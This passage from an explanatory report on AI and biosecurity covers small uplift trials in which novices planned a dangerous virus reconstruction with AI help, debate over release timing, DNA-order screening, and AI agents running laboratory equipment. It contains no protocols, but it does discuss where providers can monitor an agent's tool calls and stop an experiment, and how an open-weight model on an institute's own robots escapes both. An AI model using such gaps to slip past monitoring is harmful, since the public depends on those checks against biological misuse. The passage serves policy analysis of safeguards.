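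More recent evidence is limited. The AI company Reflection compared its Beam model with the open-weight Kimi K3 by asking novices to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus. The trial was small, covered only one virus and produced no statistically significant result, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reflection's laboratory trials of more capable models are still at an early stage.

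A co-author of Hong's trial, writing for METR (2026), wants researchers to run large trials about twice a year. The Boston trial cost $1.9 million, and four leading models came out while it was running. The co-author thinks a provider can reasonably release a closed model before such a trial ends because it can tighten the safeguards later if the result is worrying, which a developer that has published its model's files can't do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, experts and forecasters thought the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would double if a future trial found a fivefold uplift.

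### DNA suppliers and automated laboratories

Companies that make synthetic DNA to order can see a physical step that an AI provider can't. Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before shipping. This works whichever AI model the customer used, and even if they used none. RAND includes screening among several layers of protection because it thinks no single safeguard is enough. But suppliers face the same dual-use problem as AI providers, since a virologist at a recognised institute may have a good reason to order a dangerous sequence. Screening also can't stop a group that already has the virus, as the bird flu researcher's group probably did.

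AI agents that run experiments could let providers see the laboratory work itself, and such agents have begun to operate real equipment. The survey *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) describes AILA, an agent that designs experiments for an advanced microscope, operates it and analyses the results. In a 2025 study, models that answered questions well did not reliably do well with the instrument. In biology, OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a laboratory procedure over several rounds, using each round's results to plan the next. The survey's most recent example of a laboratory dealing with the consequences of automation is A-Lab, which combines robots with software that plans and interprets experiments to make new materials. In January 2026 its researchers corrected their earlier claims about how new the materials were and what the experiments had produced.

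If such an agent used a provider's model, each instruction to the equipment would be a tool call, and the provider would receive the commands and measurements as it does with a hacker's agent. A company that rented out the automated laboratory would have its own record and could inspect the samples. Either company could then stop the experiment, whereas neither could stop one done by hand. Harm would still be difficult to recognise, because the instructions for making a vaccine may look much like those for making something harmful, and A-Lab's correction shows that even the people who run the machines can be mistaken about what they have made. A state institute could also avoid both companies by using an open-weight model to control its own robots.
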